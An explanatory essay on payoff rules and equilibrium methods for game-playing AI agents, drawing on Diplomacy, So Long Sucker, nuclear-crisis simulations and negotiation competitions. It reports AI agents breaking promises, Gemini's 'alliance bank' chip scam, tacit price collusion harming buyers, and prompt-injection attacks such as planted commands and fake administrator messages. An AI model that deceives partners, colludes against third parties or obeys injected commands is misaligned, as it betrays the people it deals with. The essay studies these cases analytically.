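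As in the Lemonade Stand Game, an equilibrium strategy can fail when the others have settled on a different equilibrium. Attacking Belgium earns England 0.20 if France supports it. But if only a fraction m of the French players it meets support that attack, England averages

0.14 + 0.06m,

which is just 0.14 if they have all settled on Holland. An English player used to Holland would do equally badly among French players who had settled on Belgium. Two groups of competent agents can therefore each do well among themselves and badly as visitors to the other group.

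### Approximating an equilibrium

Finding an equilibrium is also hard. Computer scientists know of no method that quickly finds a Nash equilibrium in every general-sum game, and they have strong theoretical reasons to doubt that such a method exists. In Diplomacy, a player with 17 units and an average of 26 legal orders for each has about 10²⁴ possible sets of orders, so programs consider only a sample of plausible sets, such as 30 for each player. Seven players can still combine those in about 22 billion ways, so the programs sample from the combinations too.

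Many of them then use regret matching, which plays the reduced game over and over. After each round, it updates a number called the regret for every action a:

new regret(a) = old regret(a) + v(a) − the sum over all actions b of p(b)v(b).

Here v(a) is what action a would have earned against the others' latest choices, and p(b) is the probability that the player would choose b in that round. In the next round, the player chooses among the actions with positive regret, each with a probability proportional to its regret. If no action has positive regret, all the actions are equally likely.

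In the example, England starts by choosing either target with probability 1/2. Suppose France picks Holland. Attacking Holland would have earned England 0.20, attacking Belgium 0.14, and its mixture of the two 0.17 on average. England's regrets are +0.03 for Holland and −0.03 for Belgium, so it chooses Holland in the next round. France adjusts to England's choice in the same way. If they chose the same target in the first round, they keep it from then on. If they didn't, each switches to the other's target, so they fail to match again, and both go back to choosing either target with probability 1/2. Chance in the first few rounds therefore decides which equilibrium they reach.

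In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all these rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the guarantee is usually weaker. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes this weaker guarantee for hedge, a close relative of regret matching. Play in general approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single action.

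One weakness is that the players may need a shared coin, as the allies do in Odd One Out. England and France would each get 0.20 if one coin chose the target for both, but only 0.17 if they used separate coins.

A coarse correlated equilibrium can also include plainly bad moves. Suppose England can stay put, which gives it 0.10 and France 0.14 whatever France does. Both choose Belgium 45% of the time and Holland 45% of the time. In the remaining 10%, England stays put while France supports an attack on Belgium. England averages 0.190 from this pattern, but would earn only 0.173 by always attacking Belgium and 0.167 by always attacking Holland. France wouldn't gain by committing to one target either, so the pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though England would do better to attack either province than to stay put.

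These methods often do better in practice than the guarantee requires, and hedge often comes close to a Nash equilibrium. A designer can use their results as suggestions about how agents might play, but they don't prove that no player could gain by changing strategy.

### People who want something else

Even an exact equilibrium describes only players who maximise the payoffs in the model. The ultimatum game is the standard example of this limit. One person proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts or refuses, in which case neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, so the proposer should offer as little as possible.

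Güth and colleagues published the first experiment in 1982, and researchers have repeated it many times since. Most proposers offer much more than the minimum, and responders typically refuse about half of the offers below a fifth of the money. The inequity-averse reward described earlier can explain this. If α measures how much the responder minds being behind, an offer of a share s is worth

s − α(1 − 2s)

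to the responder, who should accept if s is above α/(1 + 2α). With α = 0.5 the lowest acceptable share is 25%, and with α = 1 it is 33%. Two people can thus have the same monetary payoffs and need different offers. Frechette and colleagues' bargaining experiment showed the same tendency.

Revenge can have a similar effect, as when betrayed Diplomacy players punish a traitor even though it worsens their own result. The punishment may benefit them later if future opponents hear about it. But people also refuse low offers from strangers they will never meet again, so reputation can't be the whole explanation.

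Some people also treat AI agents differently. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, report that several players in an earlier experiment without messages tried to identify the AI agent so they could attack it, although they often couldn't tell which player it was. These players may have expected a program to be especially dangerous, but the scoring gave them no bonus for beating one.

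A designer can add such motives to the payoffs and analyse the game again. But someone has to measure the motives first, because the payoff rule doesn't reveal them.

### DORA learns from scratch

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook AI Research tested how well equilibrium methods could perform without human examples. Their agent, DORA, learned entirely through self-play, with sum-of-squares scoring and no intermediate rewards.

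On each turn, one network proposed orders for every player and another estimated the value of the positions those orders led to. Regret matching then found an approximate equilibrium for that turn. The first network learned to propose the equilibrium orders, and the second learned to predict the equilibrium's value.

DORA also needed a way to find good orders that the first network never proposed. In one position, only two sets of Austrian orders would dislodge a crucial French unit, and choosing at random would find one of them about once in a million attempts. DORA therefore took orders that already looked good, changed the orders of units around one location, and kept the best variation if it improved on the current equilibrium.

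The researchers first tried this in France vs. Austria, a two-player variant on the full map. They invited several top players of the variant and let them practise against DORA as much as they liked. In the 26 games that counted, DORA won all 13 as Austria and scored 73% in 13 as France, the much harder side. After an adjustment to reduce the effect of luck, its overall score was 78%, which is good evidence that it was better than the best human players.

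DORA was still far from an exact equilibrium, even in a two-player game. The researchers trained another program specifically to beat it, and that program won 90.5% of their games. When DORA searched for extra orders during play, it still lost 85.8% of the games. A program can evidently play well without having a worst-case guarantee, and an approximate equilibrium may not provide one.

In seven-player games, DORA's results depended on which agents it played against. The researchers compared it with SearchBot and with an agent trained by a similar method but starting from human play. The table shows the sum-of-squares score of one agent playing against six copies of another. An agent as good as its opponents would score 14.3%.

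| One copy of | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six agents that started from human play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Agent that started from human play | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

A group of DORA agents decisively beat a single outsider, but a single DORA did slightly worse than average among SearchBots, which predict their opponents from human games. The agent that started from human play did far better among SearchBots. That agent and DORA did about equally badly when each played alone among copies of the other.

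The researchers also trained DORA a second time, changing only the random seed. One agent from the first run scored 7.5% against six from the second, and one from the second scored 3.2% against six from the first. Both runs used the same payoff rule and learning method, so neither can explain why agents from one run did so badly against agents from the other.

Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that Diplomacy probably has many equilibria, some very different from human conventions, and that self-play alone may not be enough to produce a superhuman player. The results fit that explanation well, but they don't prove that either run reached an equilibrium. In an equilibrium between seven copies of one agent, no visitor could average more than 14.3%. The researchers tried only a few visitors, and the two-player experiment shows how much damage a specially trained one can do. At the least, DORA found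 ways of playing that worked well among its copies but badly among other agents.

If an agent trained under draw-size scoring plays differently from one trained under sum-of-squares, the difference may come from the random seeds rather than the scoring rule. To tell which, the designer has to train several agents under each rule.

### Staying close to human play

One answer to the equilibrium selection problem is to make agents prefer the conventions that people already use. Jacob and colleagues did this with a method called piKL. It starts with an anchor, a network trained to imitate people, and has each player maximise

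u − λD(π‖τ),

where u is the expected payoff, π is the player's strategy and τ is the anchor's prediction of what a person would do. The weight λ sets how much the player cares about staying close to the anchor. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures the difference between the two:

D(π‖τ) = the sum over all actions a of π(a) ln(π(a)/τ(a)).

It is zero when the strategies are identical and grows when the player often chooses actions that people rarely choose. If the other players' strategies are fixed, the best choice is to play each action with a probability proportional to

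τ(a)e^(Q(a)/λ),

where Q(a) is the action's expected payoff.

Suppose people choose a familiar action 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time. The familiar action has an expected payoff of 0.20, and the unusual one 0.25. The table shows how the weight changes the choice.

| Weight λ | Probability of the unusual action | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely large | 10% | 0.205 |
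| 0.1 | 15% | 0.208 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.212 |
| 0.02 | 58% | 0.229 |
| 0.01 | 94% | 0.247 |
| 0.001 | Almost 100% | 0.250 |

At λ = 0.02, the mixture in the table has an average payoff of 0.229 and a penalty of 0.014, which leaves 0.215. Imitating people exactly would give 0.205. Always choosing the unusual action would give 0.204, because the penalty would be slightly larger than the extra payoff.

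The anchor can also break the tie between Belgium and Holland. Suppose people choose Belgium 80% of the time, and both players use piKL with that anchor. At λ = 0.02 there is only one equilibrium, in which each player chooses Belgium about 99% of the time. At λ = 0.01 there is also an equilibrium in which both nearly always choose Holland. So λ has to be large enough to rule out the less common convention, but small enough to let agents improve on human mistakes.

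Jacob and colleagues tested several values of the weight λ in Diplomacy without messages. At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the anchor did and scored about 1.4 times as much against six imitators. At λ = 0.001, it predicted human orders better than a search without an anchor and scored about 5% more.

Starting from human play without an anchor did much less to keep an agent close to how people play. In the DORA experiments, the agent that started this way matched human orders only 37.8% of the time, compared with 29.1% for DORA itself.

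### Diplodocus plays people

Jacob and colleagues added the anchor only when the agent searched for a move. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* also used it during self-play. The resulting agent, Diplodocus, trained much like DORA but used a version of piKL instead of regret matching.

To allow for differences between people, Diplodocus draws λ at random from values between 0.0001 and 0.1 when it predicts other players, but it usually chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001. In the example with the familiar and unusual actions, it would predict that a player with λ = 0.1 chooses the better action only 15% of the time, but it would almost always choose that action itself. It can therefore adapt to human habits without copying people's mistakes.

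The researchers ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, all anonymous, and the people knew that one of the other players was a program. Four agents played 50 games each, including two versions of Diplodocus trained with different ranges of λ. Another agent, BRBot, had learned to respond to a network that imitates people.

| Agent | Average score | Standard error | Rank among the 43 who played at least five games |
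| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 points | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 points | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 points | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 points | 32 |

The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is too large to be due to luck, but the researchers acknowledge that the gaps between Diplodocus, BRBot and the best human players could be. DORA played about as well as an average participant, although the same method had beaten top players in the two-player variant.

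The researchers paid the players by the hour instead of by score to discourage collusion, but this also meant that nobody lost money by pursuing revenge or playing carelessly. The agents' results in this tournament may therefore not predict how they would do against people playing for large prizes.

A separate test among programs gives a clearer idea of why Diplodocus succeeded. Its two versions scored 29% and 28% against a varied group of agents. An agent with the same network design that started from human play but had no anchor scored 15%, and DORA scored 13%. Limiting how far the 15% agent could drift from human proposals during training raised its score to 20%. Starting from human play therefore helped a little, and continuing to push the agent to stay close to it helped much more.

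### Honesty that the payoff did not reward

Cicero used piKL in the version of Diplomacy with messages. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero played anonymously in 40 games of an online league with five-minute negotiation turns. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

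The scoring gave all the points to a solo winner and otherwise used sum-of-squares, with no reward for honesty. Yet the researchers describe Cicero's messages as largely honest. The honesty came mostly from Cicero's design. Before each message, a planning program chose the orders Cicero meant to give and some likely orders for the recipient that would help Cicero. A language model then wrote a message consistent with both. The researchers had prepared the language model's training examples using a model of players' intentions trained only on conversations judged truthful.

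Cicero could still withhold information. Describing its real plans helped it coordinate with allies but might also alert a player whom it was about to attack. The researchers therefore added a filter that discarded messages likely to lower Cicero's expected score.

It could also change its mind after making a promise, since it revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message. For its final orders, it chose the action a with the highest value of

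u(a) + 0.003 ln τ(a),

where u(a) is the expected score and τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose a after the same conversation. Suppose people keep a certain promise 90% of the time and break it in a particular way 1% of the time. The second term then favours keeping it by 0.003 × ln 90, or 0.0135. Cicero would break the promise if that raised its expected score by more than 1.35 percentage points. An agent built like this can be sincere when it makes a promise and still betray its partner a few minutes later.

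Nobody could have predicted Cicero's honest messages from the payoff rule alone, because a different design with the same payoffs might have lied constantly. The league games also don't show that honesty raised Cicero's score, since no deceptive version played for comparison. Cicero considered how a message would affect the current turn's orders, but not how it would affect its relationship with the recipient later in the game, so it wasn't protecting its reputation.

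### What game theory still does well

These failures arise when designers use equilibrium analysis to predict exactly how agents will play. The analysis is much more reliable for checking whether any player has a reason to abandon a proposed way of playing.

Burgess's scoring rule rewards the second player at 17-11-6 for surrendering, so defending together isn't an equilibrium. The designer can discover this without finding every equilibrium or training an agent. Some people might defend anyway out of pride, but an agent that learns to maximise its score has an incentive to surrender.

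The same check rules out England and France settling on different targets when each knows what the other will do, because either could gain by switching. Equilibrium analysis doesn't predict which target they will choose, but it narrows the possible outcomes from four to two, setting aside the coin-tossing equilibrium. These conclusions depend on how well the model matches the game. The voting model of Diplomacy, for example, gave misleading answers about coalitions because it left out players' power to block a win.

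Equilibrium methods also make agents considerably stronger. Jacob and colleagues compared three agents in a mixed group of programs. The agent that only imitated people scored 7.9%, the one that added regret matching scored 31.3%, and the one that used piKL scored 32.9%. The difference between the last two is less than two standard errors, so it could easily be luck. Most of the improvement came from searching for an equilibrium among orders that people might plausibly give.

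piKL is itself a form of equilibrium analysis with an extra term in each player's payoff. If the anchor treats every action as equally likely, it leads to a quantal response equilibrium, an older model in which people make mistakes but make costly ones less often. Game theory can therefore allow for imperfect players, provided that somebody supplies a realistic description of them.

### Language models since Cicero

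*DipLLM* applies this approach to language models. To produce its training targets, the researchers had DipNet play games without messages and used piKL to estimate the value of its possible orders. The language model learned to favour the orders that piKL ranked higher, so it didn't have to repeat the calculation on every turn.

Among programs playing without search, DipLLM scored 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%. DORA scored 5.7%, again doing badly against agents that had mostly learned from human games. DipLLM also won more than an equal share of its games against six copies of Cicero that used search. Against six DipNets, the extra training raised DipLLM's score from 9.9% to 29.4%, so the language model's general knowledge wasn't enough by itself.

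The claim that DipLLM needed only 1.5% as much data as Cicero is approximate, because the researchers estimated Cicero's data from the computing hardware its developers used. The proof that DipLLM's training target leads to an approximate equilibrium covers only two-player zero-sum games. For seven players, the evidence is DipLLM's results against other programs, and no published test has pitted it against people. DipLLM may have picked up human conventions through DipNet, but its habits could still clash with those of six human players.

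Language models that can negotiate add another difficulty, because the same payoffs can lead to many different conversations. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) introduced software that lets any language model play Diplomacy with messages. In one experiment, a model played France with four centres and had to persuade its opponents to become friendlier after they had all been allied against it for the entire game. An equilibrium calculation could show which alliances would benefit the opponents, but not which arguments they would believe.

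*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) observes that much of the research on language models in Diplomacy focuses on final results and neglects the negotiations. It compares the tactics that people and models use in their messages. This helps a designer because two agents could earn the same average score by making very different promises, and only one of them might be able to work with people.

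## Stating payoffs to language-model agents

A designer can give a language model its payoffs in one sentence of the prompt, such as a statement of the draw-size rule. The model can then play under that rule without any training on it. This makes payoff rules very easy to change, but habits from the model's earlier training may affect its play more than the sentence does.

Suppose a model with 11 centres at 17-11-6 is given that prompt and then gives the leader the winning centre. It may have misread the rule and treated second place as a partial success. It may have interpreted the rule correctly but given more weight to keeping a promise to the leader. Or it may have tried to defend the centre but written an order that the software rejected. Because the payoff was only stated in the prompt, the designer has to work out from the model's play whether it had any effect, whereas training would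 at least have increased a known number.

### A goal that leaves out draws

*Democratizing Diplomacy* tested models from 2025 by having each play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The players exchanged three rounds of messages before each set of moves, and play stopped after the game year 1925. The standard prompt set the goal of controlling 18 supply centres, and the instructions for writing orders included "Nothing else will do." The models could also see which year the game would end.

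Read literally, that prompt is winner-takes-all. The researchers' evaluation score was very different:

score = last year alive + centres + (1925 − year of the win, for a winner only).

With years counted from 1900, a player who is never eliminated gets 25 points plus one for each centre. The table applies the formula to some invented endings.

| How the game ends for France | Value under the prompt | Evaluation score |
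| --- | --- | --- |
| Solo in 1915 with 18 centres | 1 | 53 |
| Solo in 1925 with 18 centres | 1 | 43 |
| Alive in 1925 with 17 centres | 0 | 42 |
| Alive with 5 centres | 0 | 30 |
| Eliminated in 1910 | 0 | 10 |

A solo win in the last year scores only one point more than finishing with 17 centres. Suppose France has 17 centres in 1925 and can launch an attack that either wins the game or leaves it with 12. Under the prompt, the attack is worthwhile at any chance of success, but under the score it is worthwhile only above 83%. A model that followed its instructions could therefore score worse than one that ignored them. The formula also gives a surviving loser the same credit for its centres whether or not another power wins, which rewards finishing a strong second.

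Neither the prompt nor the score gives a draw any value, so the experiment can't show whether any of the models would have sought one. A model that stopped attacking near the end might have been aiming only to survive, or it might have found nothing to attack. A designer who wants to study draws has to state what a draw is worth, who must agree to it and what happens if time runs out before they do.

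### Changing the advice but not the payoffs

Many of the models wasted turns by ordering their units to hold. The researchers rewrote the prompt in three stages to make the models more aggressive, without changing what any result was worth. The figures here are for Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model.

| Prompt | Typical advice | Orders to hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Expand aggressively and avoid passive holds | 58.9% |
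| First revision | Support your own attacks first and allies' attacks second | 45.8% |
| Second revision | Even failed attacks force enemies to defend | 40.8% |
| Third revision | Plan to capture at least one centre | 24.1% |

Devstral-Small, playing France, won three of ten games with the original prompt and nine of ten with the third revision. If the prompt had made no difference, a gap that large would occur only about 2% of the time. The third revision also included more examples of correct support orders, so some of the improvement probably came from better technique rather than more aggressive play.

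If a designer replaces a draw-size prompt with a sum-of-squares prompt and improves the playing tips at the same time, the tips could easily account for the whole difference between the two payoff rules. Tips can also work against the payoff rule. A model that follows advice to always support its own attacks first will be a poor partner in a defensive alliance, even if the payoffs make defending worthwhile. The original prompt wasn't neutral either, since it already included an instruction to expand aggressively.

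### Concerns that earn no points

OpenAI's o3 got the highest average score in these games, but its alliances may have kept it from scoring higher. With messages, it beat Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 by 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. Without messages, it led by 3.1 points. The researchers suspect that o3 avoided taking territory from its allies, and its opponents did rate it unusually well for a player with so many units. But messages may instead have helped Kimi-K2, which often threatened its neighbours. Comparing two models can't show which explanation is right.

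One exchange is hard to explain by the payoffs. o3, playing Russia, was about to eliminate Kimi-K2, playing Turkey. It offered Kimi-K2 "an honourable exit" and peace in future games if Kimi-K2 disbanded its last fleet. Kimi-K2 accepted and volunteered some information about Italy's plans. None of this was worth anything under the stated goal, but a player with no hope of reaching 18 centres also lost nothing by agreeing. This is the usual problem with winner-takes-all payoffs.

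The researchers also tracked promises made by four models in eight games each, using another language model as the judge. The models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises on average. They broke 60% to 78% of promises to support a unit or join an attack, but only 10% to 30% of promises to stay neutral. The researchers suggest the models broke the promises that would have limited them most.

Some of these betrayals may have been mistakes in writing orders. A promise of support requires an order that exactly matches the ally's move, while staying neutral requires no particular order. Only about half of the models' orders to support a move succeeded. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so a model that meant to help but named the wrong province would be recorded as breaking its word. Most of the models in the experiment have since been replaced by newer ones, which may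 make fewer such errors, so the rates are a poor guide to current behaviour.

### Taking turns when only one player can win

*So Long Sucker* is a four-player game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Players put coloured chips on piles, and a player whose chip matches the one below it captures the pile. Anyone who runs out of chips must get some from another player or be eliminated. The last player left wins, so allies must eventually turn on each other.

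*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026) describes 162 games among language models. In 146 of them, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B played each other. In the other 16, four copies of Gemini played each other. The models could send messages and write private notes.

The ranking reversed in longer games, although the payoff stayed the same. With three chips each, GPT-OSS won 67% of games and Gemini 9%. With seven chips each, Gemini won 90% and GPT-OSS 10%. A later article, also titled *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, gives 70% for Gemini and 20% for GPT-OSS in the longer games without explaining the change. The reversal is large under either set of figures, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

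Gemini also talked very differently in the two kinds of match.

| | Games against other models | Mirror matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of games | 146 | 16 |
| Mentions of an "alliance bank" | 23 | 0 |
| Mentions of "rotation" | 12 | 377 |
| Phrases counted as gaslighting | 237 | About 0 |

The alliance bank was a trick in which Gemini offered to hold an ally's chips, promised to return them and then declared the bank closed. In the mirror matches, four copies of Gemini agreed to take turns capturing piles, and each won about a quarter of the games. On average, each copy mentioned rotation about 70 times as often as Gemini did in the mixed games.

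The counts don't establish the first article's conclusion that Gemini cooperates when it expects the others to reciprocate and exploits players it recognises as weak. Four copies of one model must average 25% each however they play, so the even results would have appeared without any cooperation. Taking turns also doesn't lower any player's average chance of winning while it lasts. Showing that the copies valued fairness would require finding a player that gave up a good chance of winning to keep the rotation going.

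The talk of rotation could have a simpler cause: once one copy used the word, the others were likely to repeat it, so a few long games might account for most of the 377 mentions. Copies of the same model also tend to behave alike, much as DORA's copies were compatible with each other but did badly with outsiders. The gaslighting count is also weak evidence, because it consists of phrases such as "obviously" and "look at the board", which an honest player might use too.

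The later article reports 605 games in which one person faced three language models. The people won 88.4% of them, compared with the 25% that equal players would win, and Gemini 3 Flash won 3.7% of the time. People finished about a tenth of the games they opened. They rarely quit after being eliminated, but nearly all of the unfinished games stopped before anyone had been eliminated, so some people may have left because they were losing. That probably doesn't explain such a wide margin.

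When a model captured a pile, it targeted another model 86% of the time, compared with the 67% expected if it had chosen at random between two models and one person. A payoff rule that makes everyone's defeat equally bad should lead the weaker players to unite against whoever is winning, but these models didn't do so reliably. They mentioned the human player in their private notes 92% of the time, so they hadn't simply overlooked the threat.

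### A deadline in the prompt

A known final turn rewards betrayal, so a model that follows its payoffs should play differently as a deadline approaches. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied this in simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw a description of each action but not the number the program used to score it. The side whose action had the higher number gained territory according to the size of the gap, with some adjustments, and a side that led by five points won immediately.

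Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against itself. Nine of these 21 games had no deadline in the scenario. The other 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, when the side that held more territory won. The table leaves out the games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins without a scenario deadline | Wins with one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
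| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 typically escalated no further than moving nuclear weapons closer to the front, but with one it typically went as far as threatening the other side's cities. Claude escalated to about the same high level in both conditions, so its fall from six wins to two came largely from facing a more aggressive GPT-5.2. The numbers are small, and a change as large as either model's would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

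Other parts of the prompt changed along with the deadline. In one scenario with a deadline, the prompt said that the winner would take all of a vital resource. In another, it said that hesitation meant certain destruction. A third described the likely overthrow of the government and advised leaders to consider every option. Payne acknowledges that the deadline's effect can't be fully separated from the rest of the scenario, but thinks the deadline is the likely cause because the models behaved consistently across scenarios.

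Two of the other games cast some doubt on this. The models knew that even a game without a scenario deadline would stop after 40 turns, and these two lasted that long. In one, Claude announced a modest move on turn 40 and then threatened a strategic nuclear strike, which is how a player might exploit a final turn. In the other, GPT-5.2 played itself. One copy slowly lost territory, but neither did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. Knowing which turn was last was evidently not enough to make GPT-5.2 escalate in that game. The descriptions of what it would lose at the deadline may have mattered more than the known last turn.

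An earlier experiment by Payne and a colleague, in which models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, points the same way. 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative Researchers Say* reports that OpenAI's models largely ignored how long a game would last and even became less likely to defect near the end, when defecting is safest. The experiment used older models and a different game, so the comparison is only suggestive.

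Payne was struck that no model chose any of the eight concessions on offer. The scoring explains much of this, because a side that conceded while its opponent attacked would lose territory, and the game had no way for the two sides to agree on a division. An agent trained to win would probably avoid concessions too, so the lack of concessions is weak evidence about the models' own dispositions.

GPT-5.2's restraint is more informative, because it lost all four of its games without a deadline against other models. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made it reluctant to escalate, though he notes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. Even when it used nuclear weapons, it tried to limit the strikes to military targets, which gained it no extra territory. But the prompt may have encouraged some of this caution, because it described one of the two leaders as cautious and concerned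 with avoiding war, and the code did not specify that the goal was to maximise territory. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style.

Random accidents further complicate the results, because the program sometimes raised a nuclear-level action by one to three steps without the player's consent. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of an accident, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. Press accounts also differ on what the 95% figure measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to nuclear threats. Payne's paper reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, and that at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in the same percentage.

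Newer models have replaced all three, so the win rates shouldn't guide the choice of model today. The reversal still shows why a designer should vary the end date and the description of the stakes separately. If they change together, a model that responds to dramatic language will look like one that plans for the final turn.

### The payoff for no deal

Bargaining between two agents is simpler than Diplomacy, so it is easier to see what a prompt leaves out. The largest experiment of this kind is a competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), which invited 253 people to write prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, and each met every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. They bargained over the price of a chair and the terms of a lease and a job, and their instructions stated that they could walk away.

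Vaccaro and colleagues had another model rate how much each prompt emphasised warmth and dominance. Agents with warm prompts reached more deals, and in the lease and job negotiations, which covered several issues, they also earned more on average. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than others and dominant agents earned more. Entrants wrote their own prompts, so the warm ones may also have been better in other respects, but the trade-off between closing deals and getting good terms makes sense.

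Which style is better depends on what an agent gets without a deal. Suppose a friendly agent closes 80% of its negotiations and earns 40 points from each deal, while a tough one closes 55% and earns 50. If s is the share that end in a deal, x the payoff from a deal and n the payoff from walking away, the average is

sx + (1 − s)n.

| Payoff for no deal | Friendly agent's average | Tough agent's average |
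| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 32.0 | 27.5 |
| 18 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| 25 | 37.0 | 38.8 |

The friendly agent does better when walking away is worth less than 18 points, and the tough agent does better above that. A prompt that tells an agent to get the best deal but omits the no-deal payoff doesn't specify which case applies. The model may then treat any agreement as a success and accept terms worse than no deal.

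The designer also has to decide whose gain counts. Suppose a chair is worth 60 points to the buyer and 40 to the seller. Any price between those amounts splits the same 20 points, so the price makes no difference to an agent told to maximise the joint gain. When a negotiation covers several issues, the terms can change the joint gain. A tenant who cares most about the rent and a landlord who cares most about the length of the lease can both do better if each gives way on the issue that matters less to them. Dominant agents in the competition claimed more from their deals, but those deals created less value in total.

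Vaccaro and colleagues therefore separately scored the agent's own gain, the joint gain, the other side's satisfaction and the number of turns the negotiation took. The prompt with the best combined result made the agent prepare before bargaining by listing its priorities, its limits and the other side's likely aims. The agent with this prompt reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for its own gain and the 99th for joint gain. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o-mini and may prepare this way without being told to, so the prompt's advantage could be smaller now.

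### Joint gains at a buyer's expense

A high joint gain isn't always a good result, because it may harm people who aren't players, as in price-fixing. Suppose two sellers set their prices every day, and each is prompted to maximise its own profit. Each earns 10 if both charge a high price and 6 if both charge a low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 15 and the other earns 2.

On any single day, each seller does better with the low price. But if either seller would respond to a price cut by charging the low price from then on, both can keep the price high without exchanging a word. With a daily discount factor of δ, keeping the high price is worthwhile when

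10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 5/9. A seller that changes its prices daily and cares about the coming year will easily meet that condition.

Both sellers have read their prompts correctly, and a judge who adds up their profits would give them the best possible score. The designer has to count the buyers' losses as well, or state which ways of earning profit are forbidden. Announcing a final day would remove the incentive to keep prices high for sellers who reason backwards from it. Models that ignore the end of a repeated game, as OpenAI's did in the earlier experiment, might still keep prices high until the last day.

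### Opponents can write instructions too

When an agent's payoff is stated in text, an opponent can try to override it through the messages it sends. The agent that claimed the most value in the negotiation competition used a prompt called Inject+Voss, which had it plant commands in its messages that made other agents reveal their bargaining positions. It then rejected any offer worse than the one it knew it could get. It ranked in the bottom 4% for opponent satisfaction and lost the overall competition as a result. If the organisers had scored only each agent's own gain, the attack would have been the best strategy.

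In a similar test in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, one player had to win over six hostile opponents, all copies of Mistral-Small, using messages that included a fake administrator's command supplied by the researchers. The command made the recipients friendlier in 31% of attempts, compared with 11% for ordinary lies. The researchers measured only how the recipients rated the sender after one round of messages, so it isn't clear how many would have changed their orders.

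In 12 of the *So Long Sucker* games, people told the models to forget their instructions or obey a new rule, and the later article reports that none of the models complied. The people still won all 12 games. These attacks were cruder than the one in the negotiation competition, and the models were different, so the result doesn't show that newer models are safe.

Meta's Cicero was less exposed to this problem because a separate program estimated the score from the position on the board. A message could change what Cicero expected other players to do, but not how much a win was worth. A designer using prompted models can copy part of this by having a program calculate each option's payoff and give it to the model before every decision, separately from the opponents' messages.

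## Testing a payoff rule before relying on it

A payoff rule can look sensible and still produce agents that surrender, stall or gang up on a weak neighbour. Trial games reveal this, but games between seven trained agents take a lot of compute, so the designer should start with checks that need less. A reasonable order is to list the ways the game can end, solve a small version of it, run the same agents under two payoff rules, add players that try to exploit the rule, and then test the agents with partners they have never played with.

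### Checking the endings by hand

The designer lists every way the game could end and calculates the payoffs for the leader, a middling player and the weakest player. The table shows these payoffs for some endings that could follow from 17-11-6 under sum-of-squares scoring.

| Ending | Leader | Second player | Third player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader wins | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw at 17-11-6 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
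| The others push the leader back and draw at 14-12-8 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Second player absorbs the third and draws at 17-17 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Time runs out at 17-11-6 | 1 or 0.65 | 0 or 0.27 | 0 or 0.08 |

Both smaller players gain by pushing the leader back, as the designer would want, but the second player gains more by absorbing its only ally. Draw-size and proportional scoring have the same fault. A flat draw value avoids it because it gives the second player 0.10 for any draw.

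The last row has two values because the rule doesn't cover a time limit. Under the current rulebook, the player with the most centres wins when time runs out, so a leader with 17 can wait and the others have to attack. If the software records a draw instead, the leader has to attack. The list should also include games in which an agent crashes or stops replying, since the software will have to score those.

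### Solving a three-player miniature

The next check reduces a critical moment to a few choices. Suppose the two smaller players at 17-11-6 can each hold the defensive line or raid the other for a centre. If both hold, the game is drawn. If only one raids, that player takes the centre, but the leader has a 20% chance of breaking through and winning. If both raid, the leader always wins. The table gives the average payoffs, listing the 11-centre player's first.

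| Choices | Draw-size | Sum-of-squares |
| --- | --- | --- |
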